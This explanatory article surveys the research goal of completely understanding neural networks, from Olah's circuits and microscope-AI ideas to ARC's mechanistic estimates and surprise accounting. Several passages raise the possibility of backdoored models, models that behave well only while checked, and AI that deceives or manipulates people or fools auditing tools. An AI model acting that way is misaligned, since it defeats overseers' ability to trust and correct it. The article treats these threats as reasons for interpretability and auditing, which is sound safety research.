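# Complete understanding of an advanced AI system: ruling out hidden unsafe behaviour and learning from what the system knows

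## The goal and where it came from

Complete understanding of an AI system is a research goal in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It means explaining the whole network, with no unexplained part that could change what the network does. Researchers mainly have in mind transformative AI, which *Transparency and AGI safety* defines as AI that brings about a social transition on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody has achieved complete understanding of any large model. Some groups that sought it now aim for less, while others still pursue it.

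Chris Olah has done more than anyone to put the goal into words. He worked on interpretability at Google Brain, led the team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, and left at the end of 2020 to help found the AI company Anthropic.

### Inside a network

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers encoding an image or a text into numbers encoding an answer. It consists of layers of neurons, units that each compute one number, called an activation, from the numbers in earlier layers. Activations change with every input. The network's parameters, also called weights, are mostly multipliers on the connections between neurons, and they stay fixed once training ends. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes training as a process in which engineers show the network millions of examples and gradually adjust the parameters until it gives the classifications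 they want.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, contains a neuron that responds to cars. It takes its input from neurons that respond to windows and neurons that respond to wheels, and it responds most when windows are at the top of a patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car neuron's weights are +0.8 for windows at the top, +0.9 for wheels at the bottom and −0.7 for windows at the bottom. In a photograph of a car, the window neuron has an activation of 2 at the top and the wheel neuron has an activation of 3 at the bottom, so the car neuron computes 0.8 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.3. In a photograph of a house with no wheels, the window neuron has an activation of 2 at both the top and the bottom, so the car neuron computes 0.8 × 2 − 0.7 × 2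 = 0.2. If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "there is a wheel here". The window, wheel and car features and the weights that join them make up a circuit, a connected set of features that carries out one identifiable computation. Each feature in this example has its own neuron, but often features do not. Another neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In the layer after the car neuron, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition.

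### A program nobody wrote

No programmer chose the weights of the car neuron, and no document records what they are for. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a set of slides by Olah, compares a trained network to a computer program in which the meaning of every variable is missing. In this comparison, the neurons are the variables and the weights are the instructions. A reader can't understand an instruction to add 0.9 times one unknown quantity to 0.8 times another without knowing that the first is a wheel and the second a window.

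*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes how researchers can have full access to a neural network without understanding how it works. They can read every parameter exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number at any point in the calculation. Biologists have no such access to a cell. Yet researchers can know all the arithmetic without knowing how the network solves its task, just as a list of every molecule in the air would not explain the weather. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes its interpretability research, opens with the admission that nobody really knows how modern large language models work internally. Amodei, the company's chief executive, calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

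With enough work, researchers can understand small parts of a network. Olah and colleagues studied a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different angle. When they generated images to activate the neurons as strongly as possible, the images showed curves. When they rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron stopped firing as the next in the family started. Finally, they set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, based on their explanation of how the neurons detected curves, and it behaved much like the original. In 80,000 Hours' 2021 podcast interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions, several million times as many.

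### What testing leaves open

Developers can and do test their models without being able to read them. Olah objected in the interview that a test covers only the cases that are in the test data or that somebody thought to try. The vast majority of cases always go untried. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of twenty words, so even a trillion tests would sample almost none of them.

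Testers therefore rely on an assumption, usually unstated, that a model will behave on new inputs much as it did on similar old ones. Someone who plants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a rare, specific trigger, deliberately breaks that assumption. Olah worried more about cases that nobody plans. A model might do the right thing for the wrong reason, since an algorithm for helping the user and one for getting reward from the user may give identical answers on every test. He also pointed to language models that answered a question correctly when it was phrased one way and incorrectly in other contexts, although in some sense they had the answer all along. He expected more capable systems to sometimes change their behaviour abruptly, in ways no one would have known to test for.

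The main argument for reading a network's weights is that they determine what it does on every input, including those nobody has tried. In principle, any question about untested behaviour can therefore be answered from the weights.

### The two promises

In the interview, Olah described full success as people understanding everything going on inside a transformative AI system, so that they could be "really confident that there's nothing unsafe going on" in it. They would know that it was not lying to them or manipulating them. In a still stronger version, they would understand the system well enough to become smarter themselves by learning what it had learned about the world. A model used this way, as an instrument for looking at the world, is called a microscope AI.

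Researchers can learn from a model piecemeal, but ruling out unsafe behaviour is harder because it is a claim about the entire network, and one unexamined part can overturn it. Olah and colleagues give a modest example of piecemeal learning, a family of neurons that respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. This is a good way to find the edge of an object against a blurred background, and the researchers had not anticipated it. They could learn this while nearly everything else in InceptionV1 remained obscure. Even after all their checks on the network's curve neurons, however, they allowed that some rare stimulus other than a curve might also activate them. That possibility hardly matters for a curve detector, but investigators checking a system for a backdoor are looking for exactly this kind of rare case.

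Olah had fallback positions in case complete understanding proved too hard. Researchers might understand one part of a model, such as the part that handles social reasoning, well enough to tell whether the model was manipulating someone at that moment. Failing that, they might catch problems with some probability and get a chance to start again, or at least learn how common such problems were becoming as systems grew more powerful.

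### From the telescope to the microscope

The second promise is the older one, and it came from work on visualizing data. In *Visualizing Representations*, Olah (2015), then an intern at Google, took the activations inside trained networks, which are lists of hundreds of numbers, and flattened them into two-dimensional maps that placed similar items close together. One map showed articles from the English Wikipedia, with large regions for sports, music and films. Another showed the internal states of a network that translated English into French. The people who made it were surprised to find sentences grouped almost entirely by their first word.

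Olah compared these pictures to looking through a telescope. An astronomer learns something about the telescope by using it, but the remarkable part is what the astronomer learns about the stars. Looking into a network, he argued, teaches people about the network and perhaps even more about the data behind it. He wrote that understanding a model "has to imply understanding the data it works on". If a network succeeds because it has picked up some regularity in the world, a full explanation of its success has to include that regularity. He ended with a choice for the field between AI as a black box and AI as "a cognitive tool that extends the human mind".

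Two years later, Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen developed that last idea in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). They contrasted two views of what computers are for. In the familiar view, people give the computer a problem and get back an answer. In the other, which they traced to Douglas Engelbart's work in the 1960s, the computer gives people new concepts and operations to think with, as algebra and maps once did.

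Their main example was a tool for designing typefaces. It used a network, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, that could describe a letter with 40 numbers instead of the 4,096 in the raw image. To find the direction for "bolder", the tool averaged the 40 numbers over some bold fonts and subtracted their average over some ordinary ones. Adding a little of the difference to any font made it bolder in roughly the way a professional would. In a capital A, for instance, it lowered the crossbar so that the enclosed space did not fill with ink, although no one had programmed that rule.

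Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that the rule remained implicit in the model, so users benefited from it without ever seeing it stated. They hoped that later models would hold stronger abstractions than human experts have, and asked whether someone might discover cubism by exploring a model trained only on paintings from before cubism. They also saw a safety problem in some models of faces, where adding a smile made the face more feminine because more of the smiling people in the training data were women. They wrote that finding such faults takes careful auditing, and that it was not yet clear how to ensure an audit was exhaustive.

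### Hubinger's account of 2019

The safety argument and the microscope idea came together in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a blog post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2019). It described what Hubinger took Olah to believe about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Hubinger wrote it after long exchanges with Olah, but warned at the top that it was all his own interpretation and "not necessarily what he [Olah] actually believes". Olah replied in the comments that it was a pretty accurate description of his views at the time. He gave much of the credit to others, saying that Carter and Nielsen had deeply influenced the microscope idea and that his colleague Nick Cammarata had coined the term.

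In 2019, Hubinger listed four ways in which interpretability might make AI safer, ranked by how important Olah considered them. The first was auditing, in which developers would inspect what a system had learned before releasing it, and if they found something dangerous, would discard it and train another. Olah's team practised with an auditing game. One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it classified any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another had to identify the change from the network's internals, without looking at its mistakes. Hubinger wrote that auditing would help as long as the AI was not actively trying to deceive the tools, so passing an audit would not guarantee that a system was safe.

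Engineers who understood why their models worked could also design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. Olah expected habits to change, as they would among people who had only seen bridges made from heaps of wood. Such people would not miss structural calculations until they saw one bridge properly analysed, and then the lack of analysis elsewhere would alarm them.

The third use was feedback during training. Developers could reward a model for how it reached an answer as well as for the answer itself. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that such training might produce a model that only looks right to the people inspecting it.

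The last was microscope AI, Olah's suggestion that developers could train a model purely to predict, study what it had learned, and leave the acting to people. Most people who worried about advanced AI assumed that developers would instead build agents, systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal. Hubinger explained the difference with Google Translate. Instead of using it to get a translation, people could study the system to get the knowledge of languages that it must contain in order to translate.

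Relying on microscopes instead of agents was the most ambitious use of complete understanding. Olah was its best-known advocate, but even when the idea was first set out in full, he did not expect it to win. He agreed that agents would probably be more competitive, and Hubinger reported that he was therefore "mostly betting on the other routes". Olah had not entirely given up on the field turning away from agents, and Hubinger added that a group of developers with a long lead over its rivals might manage with microscopes for some time.

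### The decompiled program and the curve

According to Hubinger, Olah differed from many people in AI safety in believing that very strong interpretability is possible at all. Olah compared it to decompiling, which converts a program from raw machine instructions back into code that a person can follow. The code recovered from a neural network might be as large as the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but people would be able to understand it, and it would be faithful to the network. Olah believed this because networks do seem to learn meaningful features, so with enough effort, up to inspecting every neuron, someone could understand them all.

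Readers questioned both halves of the comparison. Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant, and Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, gave the working definition that the interpretable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of final accuracy. Ben Pace observed that code can be readable and still unsafe, since it is typically very hard to secure a large codebase that somebody else built without security in mind. His point implies that most of a safety review would remain to be done after the network was decompiled.

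Whether such a project is feasible for a powerful system depends on how the difficulty changes as systems get stronger. Hubinger reproduced a curve that Olah liked to draw, which plots how easy a model is to interpret against how strong it is. The simplest models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger models are harder. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. With more capacity the concepts become crisp, and the curve climbs until about human level. It then falls again as models use concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien to people. Olah's evidence for the climb was his own experience that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker image classifier.

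The goal depends heavily on scaling from understanding 50,000 parameters to understanding hundreds of billions. When 80,000 Hours asked Olah in 2021 how anyone would do this, he was optimistic partly because larger models may become easier to understand in some ways. He also hoped that patterns that recur across circuits would provide shortcuts, and thought that society might pay for a lot of human labour if the stakes were high enough.

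Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether larger models are easier to interpret and found that they were not. They showed people images that activate a given neuron strongly and images that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. When the examples were real photographs, people scored around 80 per cent for every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1).

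This is evidence against the curve, but it is not conclusive. The study included nothing older than GoogLeNet, so it did not test the step up from AlexNet that had impressed Olah. It also scored units one at a time, so it could have missed very clear features spread across many units. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) found that internal concepts matched human ones better as computing power grew, but its models were trained to be interpretable, so the result does not show whether the same happens in ordinary networks.

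Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, argued that a system can use concepts that are easy to understand and still be hard to decode. This problem would remain even if Olah were right about the climb. People use human concepts, but neuroscientists cannot identify those concepts from the brain's wiring.

The far end of the curve is more speculative. Hubinger suspected that the final drop might disappear if people had AI assistance in reading the model. A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person, would fall on the curve. Olah said he could only guess, but that it must have abstractions human players lack. He hoped people could still grasp them, though with more effort the further a system surpassed human ability. If so, people using the microscope would learn the most from the systems that are hardest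 to read.

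## Deciding what counts as complete understanding

Gabriel Goh's working definition, that a readable version should be able to replace the network with no loss of accuracy, is one of at least four standards for complete understanding. How much anyone understands depends heavily on which standard is used. By the standard that Olah's team applied to curve detectors, people had understood a circuit of about 50,000 parameters by 2021. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI safe, has a stricter standard, which so far has not been met for one network with only 432 parameters.

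### Four standards

The most natural standard is that a person who has the explanation can answer any question about the model. Olah sets a standard of this kind when he hopes to be confident that nothing unsafe is going on in a system. Anyone with the parameters can already calculate what a network does with one particular input. The hard questions are about many inputs at once, such as how often the network makes a mistake, or whether any input would lead to a dangerous answer. Meeting the standard also depends on the person, who may be unable to hold so much detail in mind. In *Competing with sampling*, an account of its research in 2025, ARC instead imagines that an algorithm would answer the questions, using an explanation in a formal language that is perhaps as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people.

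Olah's comparison with decompiling suggests another standard, that someone can rewrite the model as readable code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation to be "runnable", like an outline of a program that a programmer could make precise enough to execute. They add that the code must go through the same steps as the network, so that the values it computes at each layer closely match the network's activations. For example, one program might sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both print 5,050, but a description of the second program would not correctly explain how the first one works.

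Goh's standard concerns only the output, so an exact copy of the network would pass it without explaining anything. Accuracy is also an average, so a network and its replacement could each be right on 99 per cent of inputs and still disagree on as many as 2 per cent, if they are wrong about different ones. Causal scrubbing is a test that extends the idea of replacement to the network's internal steps. Researchers swap activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable.

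ARC's standard is that an explanation should let researchers predict a model's performance from its parameters. If they can explain why a network is 95 per cent accurate, they should be able to derive that figure without testing the network on examples.

### Typical inputs and every possible input

None of these standards specifies which inputs an explanation has to cover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a match between explanation and network "over some data distribution", meaning on the kinds of input that the researchers choose to consider, in their usual proportions. Goh's accuracy and ARC's predictions are also averages over a distribution of inputs. Suppose a backdoor changes a model's answer on one input in a trillion. An explanation that omits the backdoor would be wrong about the model's average accuracy by at most one part in a trillion, an error too small for any practical test to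 detect.

A mathematical proof could cover every input, but ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proofs are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. It must assume the worst about each interaction, and the guarantee weakens as these assumptions add up.

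Often the hard part of a proof is showing that no unexpected pattern exists. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although no one has found a pattern that would change that share. ARC would accept one tenth as a best guess and revise it if someone pointed out a pattern. It calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic explanation.

Interpretability researchers already reason this way. ARC gives the example of a circuit in which an early curve detector activates a later one. To guarantee what the later neuron does, researchers would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere in the network that cancels the signal. In practice they assume there is none unless someone finds one, but the same assumption could miss a hidden unsafe behaviour, which is also a structure nobody has found. ARC hopes to make such conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure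 and by estimating the probability of rare disasters directly instead of relying on average accuracy.

### Modular addition and group composition

Researchers have more than once announced a complete explanation of a small network, and others have later found a gap in it or a similar network that it did not fit. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. It had learned to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock that has 113 hours instead of 12. On an ordinary clock, 9 + 5 gives 2.

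They reported that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, uses trigonometry to combine the two angles into the angle of the sum, and gives the highest score to the answer at that angle. It does this on several circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each. The weights contained the wave patterns that this algorithm requires. Performance collapsed when the researchers deleted those waves, but not when they deleted the others.

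Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023) then found, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that modest changes to the architecture and training settings could produce networks that add in another way. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but they average the two positions to get a point inside it. The point's direction from the centre depends on the sum, while its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are, so the signal is weak for numbers on opposite sides. The researchers could tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the strength of the correct answer varied with the distance between the two numbers. The explanation of the original network still stands after this finding, but it cannot be applied to a similar network without checking.

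The explanation of the new algorithm was also incomplete. Researchers knew what went into its layer of neurons and what came out, but they could confirm the step between only by running it on every pair of numbers. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to put limits on the layer's behaviour using an amount of work proportional to its number of parameters. This ruled out checking every pair, so they needed to explain why the layer worked. They found that the neurons jointly approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve.

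Group composition extends the task from numbers on a clock to operations such as shuffles. Two successive shuffles of five cards always have the same effect as one of the 120 possible single shuffles, and the network has to identify which one. Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, reported that networks represent each operation as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with the matrix for each possible answer. They supported this with evidence from the weights and ablations, and claimed to have completely characterised the family of circuits that networks learn for the task.

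In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Dashiell Stander, Qinan Yu and colleagues (2024) also announced a complete reverse-engineering, but described a different algorithm. In their account, neurons sort the shuffles into classes called cosets, for instance according to where each shuffle sends the top card, and the network combines many such clues. The two accounts are easy to confuse because the weights of a neuron that sorts shuffles by coset can also be written in terms of a few of the matrices. Finding those matrices in the weights therefore does not show whether the network multiplies them.

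Two teams had each judged their explanation complete after inspecting the network's weights and testing it. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2024) compared these explanations numerically by trying to turn each one into a proof that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Neither gave a useful guarantee. With a fuller explanation of their own, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained on shuffles of five items, but not for the rest. The proof took a third of the computing time needed to check every input.

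### Mechanistic estimates

ARC asks for the same kind of derivation but does not require proof. It calls the result a mechanistic estimate, meaning a figure for a model's behaviour deduced from its parameters instead of measured on samples. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks released in January 2026, ARC proposes that explaining a trained model amounts to producing a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. Such an estimate can be very crude. For a model that chooses between ten positions, someone who has not looked at the weights might estimate an accuracy of 10 per cent.

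An example from ARC shows how mechanistic estimation differs from sampling. Suppose a function takes a string of 20 bits and returns a number, and a rough analysis suggests its average output over all 1,048,576 possible strings is 0. An investigator tries 100 strings and gets 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1, on the assumption that the untested strings are like the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate can include only what the investigator has established, so it is 100 divided by 1,048,576, or about 0.0001. If the function does always return 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, but the mechanistic estimate can't be 1 until the investigator has found that explanation.

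This strictness is deliberate, because a system that behaves well whenever anyone is checking would pass every test based on samples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview that ARC published in 2026, says that researchers should never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. The same rule applies to the network's parts, so if two neurons rise and fall together on 100 samples, researchers should not assume that they do so in general. The overview also says that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", so people still have to judge whether a method qualifies.

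ARC judges an estimate by comparing its error with the error from sampling with the same amount of computation. For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, the result of a single trial has a variance of 0.953 × 0.047, or about 0.045. With 10,000 trials, the expected squared error is 0.045 ÷ 10,000, so sampling typically misses the true accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method that uses as much arithmetic as 10,000 runs of the network has to do at least as well.

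ARC conjectures that this is always possible, and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. Under this principle, every network architecture has an estimator that works for any setting of the parameters, given a suitable explanation no longer than a fixed multiple of the parameters' length. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must take no more time than about 1/ε<sup>2</sup> runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most ε<sup>2</sup> times the variance of the network's output. These limits match the time and squared error of estimating from 1/ε<sup>2</sup> samples.

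ARC points out that the principle in this form has a loophole, because the explanation could be just the right answer. To close it, ARC splits the input into two parts. One part, the context, is drawn at random after the explanation has been fixed, and the estimator has to give the average output for that context. The explanation is too short to list the answers for every context, so it has to contain information that helps with contexts drawn later. This is a mathematical version of the demand that an explanation should let a person answer any question about the model, except that an algorithm does the answering and the questions are chosen at random.

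ARC believes the principle on the grounds that a departure from chance must have a cause. Suppose a rough analysis of a circuit predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 trials. If parts of the circuit share inputs in a way that lowers the average, an explanation can include this fact. Or only the first 10 bits of the input may matter, and the circuit may happen to return 1 for slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to identify those 10 bits, because the estimator can go through the combinations.

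The argument makes the principle plausible but does not prove it. According to Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, the evidence is mainly examples where the principle seems to hold, the lack of compelling counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning. Even if the principle is true, it means only that an explanation exists. Under a stronger version, which ARC calls "train and explain", an algorithm that tracks the network's training could build the explanation along the way, in about the time the training takes.

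### Surprise accounting

Matching sampling would make an estimate useful, but ARC does not regard it as complete understanding. For that it has a second measure, surprise accounting, which asks how surprising a network's behaviour remains once someone has the explanation. The unit is the bit. An event with probability p has a surprise of log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits, so a fair coin that lands heads has 1 bit and ten heads in a row have 10. The total is the sum of two parts:

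Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first part counts every coincidence in the explanation. Without it, people could make any behaviour look inevitable by adding enough special conditions.

ARC illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs. Without an explanation, each result is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

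An observer may then notice that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate gives "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise of each result falls to log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits. The observation adds 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The total is 1 + 256 × 0.415, or about 107.25 bits.

The top and bottom halves of the circuit also have related patterns of NOT gates. Describing this relation takes another 15 bits and makes "true" only a little more likely, so the total barely changes, to 107.17 bits. But wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Describing this takes 7 more bits, and together with the earlier patterns it shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. The final gate therefore computes "something or its opposite", which is always true. No surprise remains, and the full explanation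 takes 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

ARC decides whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of optimisation that went into the model. If training in effect picks one setting of the parameters out of 2<sup>k</sup> equally likely ones, it has applied k bits of optimisation, enough to produce k bits' worth of coincidences. The explanation is complete if its total surprise is at most k bits. If the total is larger, the explanation contains coincidences that training does not account for, and there is probably a better explanation.

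An explanation therefore need not be elegant. If a network has simply memorised a list of facts, a table of those facts is a good enough explanation, provided that no other explanation has a lower total. A weakness of the method is that the count depends on a starting assumption that the circuit doesn't determine. Counting the OR gate as 1 bit assumes that it had to be either an AND or an OR, with equal chances, and a different assumption would change the count.

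### A network with ten parameters

ARC has carried out the whole procedure on a network that receives two random numbers, x and then y, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Its task is to give the position of the second-largest number, which here is the smaller of the two. The network has two neurons, A and B, which it updates after each number. Two of its parameters connect the input to the neurons, four connect the neurons to each other and to themselves, and four connect the neurons to two output scores, one for each position. The network chooses the position with the higher score.

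ARC also built an easier-to-follow version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. After the network reads both numbers, A holds y − x and B holds x − y, with any negative value replaced by zero. The first position scores A − B and the second scores B − A. If the numbers are 3 and 5, A is 2 and B is 0, so the scores are 2 and −2. The network chooses the first position, which is correct because 3 is the smaller number.

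The trained network is a less tidy version of the handmade one. For comparison, ARC rescaled its neurons so that the weights from the input became 1 and −1, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. The signs of all ten parameters then matched those of the handmade network. Of the four weights among the neurons, the two that feed a neuron's value back to itself lay between −1 and 0, and the two that connect one neuron to the other were at least 1. These ten checks on signs and four on sizes each have a yes-or-no answer, so together they count as 14 bits.

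The next step uses the fact that each neuron outputs zero when its sum is negative. Every pair of numbers is a point on graph paper, with x across and y up. The sign of x and which neurons are active at the end divide the paper into six wedges that meet at the centre. Within each wedge the network is linear, and the second position's score minus the first's is ax − by, where a and b are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. If this difference is positive, the network chooses the second position, which is correct whenever x is larger than y.

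In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active at the end. Each of these wedges lies entirely on one side of the line x = y, so the correct answer is the same throughout the wedge. To prove that the network always gives that answer, ARC only had to check which of a and b was larger, which used 1 bit per wedge, or 4 bits in all.

The diagonal runs through the other two wedges. There the network's output must switch exactly where x equals y, which is possible only if a and b are equal. In the trained network they agree to within about one part in 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048. A match that close would happen by chance about once in 2,048 times, so it counts for 11 bits, and the two wedges together count for 22.

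This small mismatch also determines the error rate. The network switches its answer along a line tilted slightly away from the diagonal, so it is wrong about pairs that fall in the sliver between the two lines. The slivers in the two wedges together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. All directions from the centre are equally likely and a full turn is 2π radians, so the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. ARC ran the network and measured an error rate very close to this.

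The estimate took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of trials to be as precise. Its total surprise is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, with almost nothing left over because the prediction is nearly exact. ARC thinks training plausibly applied about 40 bits of optimisation, since reaching such high accuracy probably required making a and b nearly equal. ARC is therefore "relatively comfortable" in claiming full understanding. However, even in this case, its clearest success, ARC relied on judgement for the amount of optimisation and did not measure it separately.

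### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC essentially checked the ten-parameter network one wedge at a time. It would not accept this approach as an explanation of a much deeper network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The number of checks would soon exceed the number of bits needed to write down the parameters, which is the most optimisation that training could have applied.

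The next network has 32 parameters, finds the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. To avoid checking every region separately, ARC looked for approximate symmetries, which let one calculation stand in for several. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which used different amounts of computing and were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but is less sure than with the smaller one. This is the largest network in the collection for which ARC makes that claim.

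The third network, with 16 internal neurons and 432 parameters, finds the second-largest of ten numbers with an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. ARC looked for features in it, much as Olah's team had done in image classifiers, and found some. One neuron approximately holds the largest number so far, not counting the most recent. Others hold the largest number when one particular entry is left out, minus the latest number. Such values are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. In the sequence 3, 9, 5, for example, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 5.

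ARC could explain five neurons in this way. Most of the other 11 have many more connections, and ARC could not separate what they do. It used the same principle to build a network by hand. That network was 99 per cent accurate, but it used 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built one. ARC's descriptions of the five neurons were also approximate, and it had no way to tell how the small errors would add up.

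| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the handmade network | Best mechanistic estimate against sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% | far more efficient |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | roughly equal |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% | none that matches it |

The handmade networks show how much the standards can differ. Each is readable and could replace its trained counterpart without losing accuracy, so each passes Goh's test. Yet the largest trained network is wrong on 4.7 per cent of inputs, and its handmade counterpart on about 1 per cent. So on at least about 3.7 per cent of inputs, the trained network is wrong and the handmade one is right. Someone who took the handmade network as an explanation of the trained one would not expect those mistakes.

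ARC considers its explanation of the 432-parameter network incomplete because it could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. It would consider an estimate that merely matched sampling a major research breakthrough, and full understanding by surprise accounting harder still. Large language models can easily perform the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC argues that anyone who hopes to understand those models completely should be able to understand the AlgZoo networks first. This argument is strong against a claim of complete understanding but weaker against narrower aims, since someone might learn whether a model is lying without being able to derive its accuracy.

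### Progress since AlgZoo

ARC published the 432-parameter network as an open challenge. To succeed, a method must match the efficiency of sampling when results are averaged over many slightly altered copies of the network, so that one lucky guess does not count. Several readers took up the challenge in the comments.

One reader found that four of the neurons track the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. A formula based on these three quantities accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the signals reaching the four neurons, though closer to 95 per cent for some subsets. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produced this behaviour, and had not looked at most of the other neurons.

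Martin Keane sorted the neurons into types, including "comparators", which react to the largest numbers, and "wave neurons". He found that removing almost any neuron badly reduced the network's accuracy. The network also seemed to encode its answer differently depending on whether the second-largest number came before or after the largest. Hilton asked in reply whether the argument could yield an estimate of the accuracy. That would require deducing the relations between neurons from the weights, whereas Keane had partly observed them by running the network. In a later comment, apparently on the same challenge, Hilton called the readers' progress "fairly marginal" and wrote that "we are not much closer to succeeding". He recalled no other specific effort on the networks in the previous six months.

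ARC's own progress has been on a different problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied untrained networks with random weights. Given a network's weights, their method estimates its average output over random inputs without running it on any. The method starts with a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description. The simplest version tracks averages and overall spread. More detailed versions also track how neurons vary together, in pairs and in larger groups, and so capture departures from a bell curve.

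On networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling with the same amount of compute. With four hidden layers, their squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved, for a simplified class of networks, that their method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough and the required precision is high enough.

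A network with random weights has not learned anything, so these successes do not involve explaining a learned algorithm. The method assumes the weights have no special structure, but training creates structure. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, the approach worked slightly less well than ordinary training. They suggest this was because their estimates are reliable only for random networks. They propose separating a trained network's weights into a structured part and a random part, but have not yet shown how to do it.

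ARC has set up a public contest on the random-network problem, in which entrants try to get the smallest error for a fixed amount of computing. The first round with prizes used networks with 32 hidden layers, because ARC's existing methods scale poorly with depth. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the next round used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, with submissions due by 17 October 2026. ARC acknowledges in its announcement that good methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". It decided against using trained networks partly because entrants could run large numbers of them in advance and fit a formula to the results, which would probably beat any method based on understanding.

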